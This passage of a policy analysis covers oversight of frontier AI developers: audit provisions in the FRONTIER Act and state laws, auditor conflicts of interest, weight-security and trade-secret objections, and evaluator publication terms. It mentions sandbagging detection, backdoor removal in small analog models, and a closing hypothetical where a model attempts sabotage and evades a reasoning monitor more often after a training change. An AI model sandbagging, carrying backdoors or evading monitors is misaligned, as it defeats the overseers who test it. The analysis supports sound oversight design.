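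The Attorney General, who would have to sue the developer, would still see only the redacted version. The Under Secretary would get the full report but not the evidence behind it, because the right to supporting materials applies only to licensed assessments. Congress could fix this in section 4(c)(5) by giving both officials the unredacted compliance report and its supporting materials.

### State audit laws

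Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* treats as the main difference between it and the similar laws in California and New York. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose their own safety work, so it gives outside auditors no comparable right to inspect the developer.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which could then use the certification to defend themselves in court. Certification would be voluntary, so auditors would have only the access that developers agreed to in order to be certified. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have the state enrol AI auditors and regulate their conduct. This could make auditors more trustworthy but would not give them access to developers' offices.

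Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's audit requirement clearly falls in the second area, and New York's disclosure rules in the first. SB 813 might survive because it offers developers a benefit they don't have to seek. AB 1405 would probably survive too, since its duties fall on auditors. States could then regulate auditors but could not require developers to hire them.

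Illinois could argue that the word "new" protects obligations that existed before the federal law. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such obligations, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. A court would probably side with the sponsors.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas, so it may survive. The federal bill has no equivalent, an omission that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. The omission would also weaken the audits, because an auditor can ask to interview an engineer, but the bill wouldn't protect the engineer from dismissal for answering candidly.

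The timing is also a problem. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the limits on state law would apply immediately, but compliance audits wouldn't have to begin until March 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late August 2027 to write the licensing rules. If the first licence followed six months later, very large developers would then have a year to hire an auditor, and the auditor's first report might not arrive until the summer of 2029. By then, Illinois would have been unable to enforce its own audits for more than two years.

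Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have restricted the states for three years. The July text sets no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thought even three years was too long and called it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

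Trahan's revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide which ones do. A state might, for example, require only one audit a year but guarantee the auditor white-box access to the model. A developer could argue that the federal law is stricter because it requires two reports a year, while the state could argue that its single audit would find more.

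### What developers propose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Under OpenAI's, from June 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release, and each large developer would hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with safety requirements.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's plan clause by clause and points out that the government's evaluators could not block a release and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Like the FRONTIER Act, the plan would also override state laws before the federal testing methods and the assessors existed.

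Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later, would give the government more power. Khan describes it as a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which officials could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The comparison leaves open who should carry out the tests, because the FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. That practice drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

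ARI opposes starting with private auditors because, in its view, no healthy market for them exists. Under its blueprint, government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough private capacity emerged, each developer would also choose a private auditor for each area of risk. Later, the government would assign a second private auditor, while its own examiners continued to do a share of the work. ARI would let private auditors check whether a developer follows its framework, but never decide whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act gives that decision to the licensed auditor.

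### Expertise and fees

Private auditors can pay more than the civil service and hire faster, which matters when few people know how to test a frontier model. They can also subcontract. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor bring in a specialist in biological weapons, for example, while remaining responsible for the result. ARI thinks the government could build the necessary expertise with special hiring and pay powers, and would need private help mainly because of the volume of work. Khan argues that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be both quicker and more independent. The FRONTIER Act's own timetable supports that view, since officials would have to set up a licensing system before any auditor could start.

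Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they inspect usually pay them. If an auditor had two frontier developers as clients, losing one might cost it half its income. The auditor would know that the developer decides whether to renew its contract, so the developer would not have to ask for a favourable report. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a different auditor the following year.

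The bill leaves most of the rules on licensed auditors' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. An applicant has to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, which will be hard for a firm whose income comes mostly from AI developers' fees. American law already goes further for financial auditors, barring them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and requiring the lead partner to step aside after five years. The restriction on consulting would address a conflict like Accenture's at Anthropic.

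The threat of losing its licence gives an auditor some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the auditor verified falls short, unless the auditor identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An auditor might therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The threat would also be less credible if only two or three bodies held licences, because revoking one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

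Lawsuits would add little pressure on auditors. The bill protects a licensed auditor from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost billions of dollars in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor at all. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms could insure against such claims, but Congress could have capped the damages and kept some liability for gross negligence.

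There is good evidence that changing who pays the auditor improves the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

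An AI auditor's work is harder to recheck because, unlike a smoke reading, a judgement about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks often has no right answer. It is therefore more important that the developer doesn't choose the auditor. The Under Secretary could assign each very large developer an auditor from the licensed list and pay the auditor from a levy on the industry. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress would mainly have to raise the fee and let the Under Secretary spend it on audits.

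## The security objection

An inspector, whether an official or a licensed auditor, is one more person who could lose or steal what a developer is trying to protect. The worst loss would be the model weights, because nobody can recall them once they leak. A thief can copy them, train away the safety measures and run the model on machines the developer can't reach. Each inspector may also need an account, a laptop or a copy of the material, which hackers can attack. A supervisor that holds material from several developers is a more attractive target than any single developer.

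BSA, the software association, made part of this argument when it asked the European Commission to drop access to weights. Wills supports supervision but accepts that supervisors would attract hackers. Charnock and colleagues set out much of the case against deeper access, though they favour it. An evaluator who studies a developer's filters learns how to get past them, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

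The objection looks stronger from a developer's position than from the public's. Suppose there are five developers, and thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing any one developer's weights. A supervisor takes copies of all five models and protects them as well as the developers do. Each developer's risk roughly doubles, to just under 4%. The chance that thieves get at least one frontier model rises only from 9.6% to 11.4%, because they already had five places to try. However, the chance that they get all five at once rises from almost nothing to 2%.

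Inspection could also reduce the risk of theft by exposing poor security. If it halved each developer's own risk to 1%, the chance of at least one model being stolen would fall to 6.8%, even with the supervisor's copies. Developers can probably improve their security. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, their researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

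### When hackers got into a supervisor

The best-documented precedent is a breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank supervisor. The law firm WBK reports that hackers had access to more than 100 email accounts and about 150,000 emails between May 2024 and February 2025. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the intruder had used an administrator-level service account, a type of account that software uses to do routine jobs. The emails included information that banks had given their supervisors.

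Many banks learned of the breach from the news, according to S&P Global. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (2025) that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending the OCC information electronically. A supervisor with poor security can therefore lose both the data and the cooperation it depends on.

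The European Commission has had a breach too. In March 2026, hackers attacked the cloud platform that hosts its public websites, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. Bloomberg's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that the hackers may have taken internal data, but a spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems. This breach is weaker evidence for the security objection, since the AI Office would presumably not keep model weights on a platform for public websites.

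Neither breach involved model weights, which a supervisor could keep on a separate network. But supervisors would still discuss their findings by email, and a message about an unfixed weakness in a developer's filters could be very useful to an attacker.

### How long it takes to steal a model

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long sending them would take at three speeds. For comparison, it also includes the results of a large test (100,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each, or 400 megabytes) and a 10,000-character memo describing a new training method.

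| Outgoing speed | Model weights | Test results | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Less than a second | Almost instant |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 32 seconds | Almost instant |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 53 minutes | Less than a tenth of a second |

A limit of 1 megabit a second would therefore let an inspector take out the test results within an hour but make stealing the weights very slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such limits into the hardware around "weight enclaves", the isolated networks where a developer would train and run its most sensitive models. A hardware limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but doesn't prevent it. The OCC's intruders had about nine months, long enough to send 2 terabytes at 1 megabit a second. A thief could also compress the weights to half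 a byte per parameter, at some loss of quality, and finish in 46 days.

The limit also affects which tests an inspector can run. If a model had 100 layers that each produced 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token, its activations for a million tokens would fill 3.2 terabytes, more than its weights. An examiner looking for signs of sandbagging would therefore have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. Inspectors would need an exception, because that reasoning is some of their best evidence.

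*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method could improve every model the thief later trains. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method.

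The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. At their highest level of protection, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. This conflicts with supervision, because a supervisor's staff are supposed to understand a whole company and compare it with its competitors. A supervisor could use a separate team for each developer and let managers compare the teams' findings without seeing the underlying methods. It could also examine the training algorithm only when a specific question required it, which Bennett expects to be rare.

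### RAND's security levels

Whether a supervisor is secure enough depends on who is trying to break in. The usual starting point is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions.

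| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
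| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others and requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop such operations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a first attempt to say what SL5 requires in practice. They want developers to be able to adopt it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets.

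These levels suggest that legislators should require a supervisor to protect a developer's material at least as well as the developer does. If a supervisor copied weights from an SL4 developer to an SL2 network, an attacker would only need to defeat SL2 protections to steal them. The European Commission's regulation on access to models lets the Commission dismiss an outside expert whose security lapses, but it doesn't name a level that experts have to meet.

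### Clearances and secure rooms

The draft SL5 standard would severely restrict visitors. Only people with the highest of its five levels of vetting could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff with less vetting, would need a continuous escort, and everything they did would be logged. The most sensitive areas would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

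Government inspectors might meet the vetting requirement more easily than the developer's own engineers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a capable state's agents, and they leave open whether governments will have to help. An inspector with a government security clearance could therefore be a smaller risk than many of the developer's own staff. But clearances can take months, and requiring them would probably exclude many foreign researchers from a field with few experts.

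Clearances also protect only against theft by disloyal staff. The hackers who breached the OCC instead used an administrator account. Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions that would help more against such an attack, including accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what a person's job requires. Secure rooms stop people from photographing or emailing a document, but people can still remember what they read.

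### Three places to run the test

The choice of location matters more than any of these precautions, because it determines whether a second copy of the weights exists.

| | Developer's premises | Supervisor's own computers | Remote session in a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer | The developer and the supervisor | The developer, or a host that both sides accept |
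| Who could copy them? | The developer's staff and hackers, or an inspector if the controls fail | The same people, plus the supervisor's staff, contractors and hackers | Anyone who defeats the seal or the controls on what leaves it |
| Which tests are possible? | All, if the developer's systems allow them | All, if the supervisor has the chips, code and skills | Those the environment allows, which can include fine-tuning and reading activations |
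| Who could watch or alter the test? | The developer | The supervisor, but not the developer | Ideally nobody, but in practice whoever controls the hardware or approves the code |

Testing at the developer's premises creates no extra copy of the weights, but it makes the examiner dependent on the developer. The developer could record the questions or connect the examiner to a better-behaved version of the model. Comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of those in use would reveal a substitution, as long as the developer supplied both honestly. The draft SL5 standard would make the problem worse, because it bans writing code interactively inside a weight enclave and requires all code to pass testing first. If the developer did that testing, it would see in advance how the examiner planned to look for sandbagging.

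A supervisor with its own copy of the model can test in secret and repeat the test later. But an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the supervisor would need 25 of them just to hold 2 terabytes of weights, and more to fine-tune the model. It would also need the developer's software to run the model properly and a new copy after each significant change, and securing all this would be harder than paying for it.

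The simplest remote session uses an API, the option Charnock and colleagues favour. It protects the weights from the examiner, but the developer can still see the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's need for privacy has received too little attention, and that neither current practice nor existing proposals give both sides enough privacy.

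A sealed environment is meant to solve this by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It would work roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test and on what results may leave.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights and the supervisor sends encrypted questions. Only the chip can decrypt them.
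4. The chip runs the test, releases the agreed results and erases the rest.

Hardware security isn't yet strong enough to protect the most valuable models. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chips' security designs don't cover physical attacks, so whoever has the machine might be able to break in. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection also depends on a separate processor. Even if the hardware protection holds, someone might combine several permitted operations to extract information that none of them would reveal alone. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools need to become more efficient for large models, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

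For now, the weights should normally stay with the developer. The examiner should connect through a restricted interface, or go to the developer's premises for work that needs activations. A supervisor should take a copy only if it has reason to think the developer is interfering with the tests. It should then copy only one model, keep the copy on an isolated network and delete it by a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act would allow this approach because it lets developers impose reasonable, narrow security protocols on licensed auditors.

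### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable logs of the Commission's tests, which keeps the tests secret, but organisations also rely on logs to detect theft. The OCC learned of its intruder because Microsoft noticed a service account interacting unusually with staff mailboxes. If a developer turned off similar monitoring for a week-long evaluation, a disloyal employee who knew the dates could steal the weights that week, and investigators might later be unable to tell whether the employee or the examiner was responsible.

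The developer can detect the theft of weights without reading the examiner's questions, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. It could keep recording who connected, when, and how much data left the building, but not the prompts, answers or test code. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic would work without any logs. Because the Commission can disable logging only as far as the evaluation requires, it would have trouble justifying an order to switch off a simple traffic counter. However, a burst of activity on the counter could reveal that the examiner was fine-tuning the model.

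The system could also keep a full log that the developer can't read. It would encrypt the log, and an independent custodian would hold the key and release it only if there were signs of a theft. The developer would keep a hash of the log, so that nobody could change it without being detected. The log would help investigators establish what happened, but it wouldn't raise an alarm in time to stop a thief.

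Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect this way, because a traffic counter would not detect a stolen memo. The developer would need to record which design documents each visitor opened, and that record would reveal what the visitor was investigating. The Commission's power to have logging turned off covers only its access to the model, so a developer could argue that it may keep logging access to its document library. If an examiner needs to read design documents secretly, someone has to accept a risk of either theft or interference with the investigation.

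### Small models as substitutes

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to study a frontier model without exposing its weights. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish a much smaller one, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the small model on the same data, with a similar design, and then teach it to imitate the large one. Researchers could examine the small model freely and apply what they learned to the large one.

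This works only if findings carry over from small models to large ones. The paper's main evidence is an experiment by Oozeer, who also co-wrote the paper, and colleagues. In a model with half a billion parameters and a planted backdoor, they found a change to the activations that stopped the backdoor from working. They adapted the change to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the backdoor went from working almost every time to less than 5% of the time. In a second study, by Lee and colleagues, similar changes carried over from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

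These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a model with a trillion parameters would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. If researchers can use the analog to find a fix for the large model, criminals may also be able to use it to find a way past the large model's safeguards. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, but the developer can't withdraw the analog afterward if that evaluation misses something.

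They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, including 5,700 chip-hours to train it from scratch. That looks far too low for a model trained on the same data. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed, 5,700 chip-hours would train a model of that size on about 170 billion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training on that much data would cost roughly $6 million at the prices they use, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

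Testing an analog can't show a supervisor whether the large model is dangerous, because the developer deliberately makes the analog less capable. If only the large model can provide enough virology knowledge to help a terrorist, tests on the small one won't reveal it. The proposal also leaves out models that a company never releases, and the analog may not arrive until three months after the large model is in use.

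Analogs would be more useful to a supervisor as practice material. A developer could give one to the supervisor confidentially, before release, instead of publishing it. Examiners could use it to build and debug their probes on their own computers, then spend their limited time with the large model running tests they already knew how to run. If hackers stole the analog from the supervisor, the developer would lose something of value, but not its best model.

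## The trade-secret objection

Developers object that access exposes their trade secrets, however good the supervisor's security is. Inspectors remember what they read, and a developer can lose valuable information that way.

Under American federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily work it out. The owner doesn't have to register it, and the protection lasts until the information becomes public. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) attributes AI companies' heavy reliance on this protection to the limits of copyright and patent law. Copyright requires a human author, but model weights come from a mathematical process. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm.

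Training methods probably have the strongest claim to be trade secrets. A rival that learned how to train an equally good model with half the chips could start saving money at once. The data mixture, meaning the proportions of code, books, web pages and other text in the training data, can also qualify. Its selection and balance are secret even if anyone can obtain the text itself.

Evaluation results have a more mixed claim to trade-secret protection. A record showing that an expensive training method failed could save a rival from trying it. But if a result shows that a model helped a tester plan an attack, the developer's main reason for keeping it secret is to avoid bad publicity, and a competitor could do little with it except criticise the developer. The developer would struggle to show that such a result was a trade secret, although other laws may still treat it as confidential.

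### Three ways to lose a secret

Publication does the most damage, because it gives the secret to every competitor and ends its legal protection. Musser adds that even a general description of how a company collects its data could help someone plant manipulated text where the company will collect it.

An inspector who takes a job with a rival can do similar damage on a smaller scale. The information is still legally a trade secret, so the developer can sue. But the developer has to prove that the rival got the idea from the inspector and not from its own researchers.

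The government could also use what it learns for purposes other than safety. Records of a data mixture might show that a developer had trained on pirated books, which would interest prosecutors. A defence ministry negotiating to buy a model might want to know its running costs. Redacting the public report would not prevent such uses, or stop an inspector from taking what they learned to a new job.

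### When disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data to register its pesticides. The EPA wanted to publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

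The Court's answer depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before 1972, the statute didn't mention secrecy. Monsanto could not reasonably expect the EPA to keep the data to itself, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978, the statute openly allowed the EPA to publish health, safety and environmental data. Companies knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell, so disclosure on those terms was not a taking.

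Even where there was a taking, Monsanto's remedy was compensation, not an order to stop the EPA.

Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the law by 2–1. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. One judge in the majority thought publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other applied the more flexible *Penn Central* test, which weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

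In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the drug industry's takings claim against an Oregon law in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The law requires drug companies to explain certain price increases and lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Applying *Penn Central*, the court reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, that Oregon has long allowed such disclosures, and that a company can avoid the law by not selling drugs there. It added that a secret compilation might keep much of its value if the state published only part of it. One judge dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on the takings claim. The industry had challenged the whole provision before Oregon ever used it, so a company could still win a case about a particular publication.

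The Supreme Court may review the ruling. One question in the industry's petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026). On 22 June 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), who works for an advocacy group that wants the Court to reverse the decision, cites an estimate in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court eventually hears 70% to 75% of such cases.

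### xAI's challenge in California

The first big test of the trade-secret objection in AI is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the datasets' sources and owners. Elon Musk's xAI sued days before the law took effect in January 2026. It argued in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

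In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims about its own too abstract. xAI's case was difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, so a company may be able to comply without revealing much.

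xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical and cited the drug-pricing decision, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Developers have a better argument, raised in the law firm commentary on Mondaq, that AB 2013 also covers systems they released before it existed, so they could not have accepted its terms in advance. *Monsanto* helps them only partly, because the Court found no taking when the statute had been silent. But the pesticide industry had been heavily regulated for decades, which gave Monsanto reason to expect disclosure. Frontier AI has a much shorter regulatory history, so developers can more plausibly say they did not expect the law.

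In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the drug-pricing case, xAI warns that no trade secret is safe if regulating an industry is enough to defeat the owner's expectations. This is a serious criticism of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, but it applies to forced publication and has little bearing on inspection.

### Why a confidential report is different

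A developer that gives a supervisor its training method in confidence keeps most of the method's value, because its rivals still don't know the method. That makes a taking much harder to prove under *Penn Central*. The takings claims by Monsanto, the tobacco companies, the drug industry and xAI all concerned publication, and Monsanto's also concerned use for competitors' benefit. None of them establishes that officials must pay a company merely for reading its secrets.

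A supervisor could still cause a taking by misusing what it reads. If it promised secrecy and then used one developer's method to help another, *Monsanto* would support a claim for compensation.

Confidentiality is less useful against a claim of compelled speech, which xAI also makes. The Ninth Circuit has applied its strictest test to laws that made internet companies report opinions on controversial subjects, such as which content was harmful to children, and it would apply that test whether or not the state published the report. A developer could argue that a compulsory essay on catastrophic risk should face the same test. A demand for existing logs and test scores is less vulnerable to this claim because the company hands over facts, not opinions.

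### What officials must keep secret

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets or other confidential business information unless the law authorises it. Officials who break it can face a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act doesn't generally cover private auditors or state officials, so a law that gives them access needs its own penalties for disclosure.

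The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

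An unpublished safety evaluation would probably meet this test even if it contained no trade secret. That should reassure developers, but it also means an agency could withhold an embarrassing result that no competitor could use. Since 2016, agencies have also been allowed to withhold a record only if they foresee some harm from releasing it, and courts are still working out how much this restores the old requirement. Exemption 4 doesn't permit an agency to withhold anything from Congress.

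If Exemption 4 covers a record, the Trade Secrets Act usually bars the agency from publishing it voluntarily. A supervisor could therefore need express permission from Congress to warn the public. Musser suggests that legislators avoid promising continued secrecy, so that a company can hardly claim that publication broke a promise. But developers would share less with a supervisor that did not promise secrecy.

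The 1978 pesticide law offers a better model. It allowed the EPA to publish safety data but protected manufacturing and quality-control processes. An AI law could similarly promise to keep weights, code and training methods secret, while stating from the start that the supervisor may publish safety findings. Musser also recommends a procedure for claiming compensation, such as the arbitration that pesticide companies had to use before going to court. The Massachusetts law failed partly because it lacked such a procedure.

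### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission's 2026 regulation applies this part of Article 78 to its outside experts, so they must delete data too, even though the regulation doesn't state that duty itself. The experts must also obey the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which continues to bind people after they leave their posts.

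These duties are clearer about who can see the information than about how officials can use it. Article 78 also lets the Commission and national governments share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with those regulators to protect it.

Articles 8 and 9 of the regulation cover proceedings that may lead to a fine. Suppose the Commission accuses one developer of inadequate testing and relies partly on records from a competitor. The accused developer needs to see those records to defend itself, but the competitor doesn't want to reveal how its tests work.

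The European Commission addresses this by giving the accused company redacted copies of the documents cited in the preliminary findings. It shows the unredacted file only to a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the company has named in advance. They can't be employees of the company, and they can't pass on what they read. If they join the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must promptly tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

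A company that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can also publish a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission has to adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

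### The negotiations over publication

American evaluators who work by agreement must negotiate these matters with each developer. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive had said a few weeks earlier that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence".

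People familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another said there were arguments and redactions because some of the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk is also what companies consider valuable intellectual property.

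Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

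Two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. METR and Apollo later obtained better terms than the companies had first demanded, since neither developer can redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Observers would protect secrets but seriously weaken the evaluation, because staff would speak less freely in front of them. Recording which design documents the evaluator opens would be less intrusive.

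A ban on working at two developers is more reasonable for individuals than for whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can use a separate team for each. If the ban applied to organisations, each evaluator would have to choose one developer, and nobody outside the industry could compare the developers.

### A finding that rests on a secret

Suppose a developer has a secret method for training a model to reason more briefly, which cuts the cost of running it by 30%. An evaluator tells the model to attempt 100 acts of sabotage in a test environment before the developer uses the method, and another 100 after. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 90 attempts before and 55 after. The difference of 35 percentage points has a standard error of about six, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method has made the model harder to monitor,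 but the best evidence for this includes details that a rival could use to cut its own costs.

| Redaction rule | What the public sees | What the supervisor sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can remove anything it calls confidential, and the evaluator can't mention the removal | The evaluator tested the monitor | The public version | The full report |
| The developer can remove confidential details, and the evaluator can describe the gap | Monitoring got worse, but the developer withheld the figures and the cause | The public version | The full report |
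| The supervisor receives everything and rules on each redaction | Detection fell from 90% to 55% after an undisclosed change in training | The full report, the training records and the test prompts | The full report, without the test prompts |
| The evaluator must publish everything | The finding, the method and the test prompts | The same | The same |

The supervisor's ruling gives the public the most useful fact without telling rivals how to save 30%. It also lets someone other than the developer check whether the redactions are honest. If the developer can't see the test prompts, it can't train the model to pass that particular test. If the supervisor later proposed a fine, it could show the prompts to the developer's outside experts, much as the EU rules allow.

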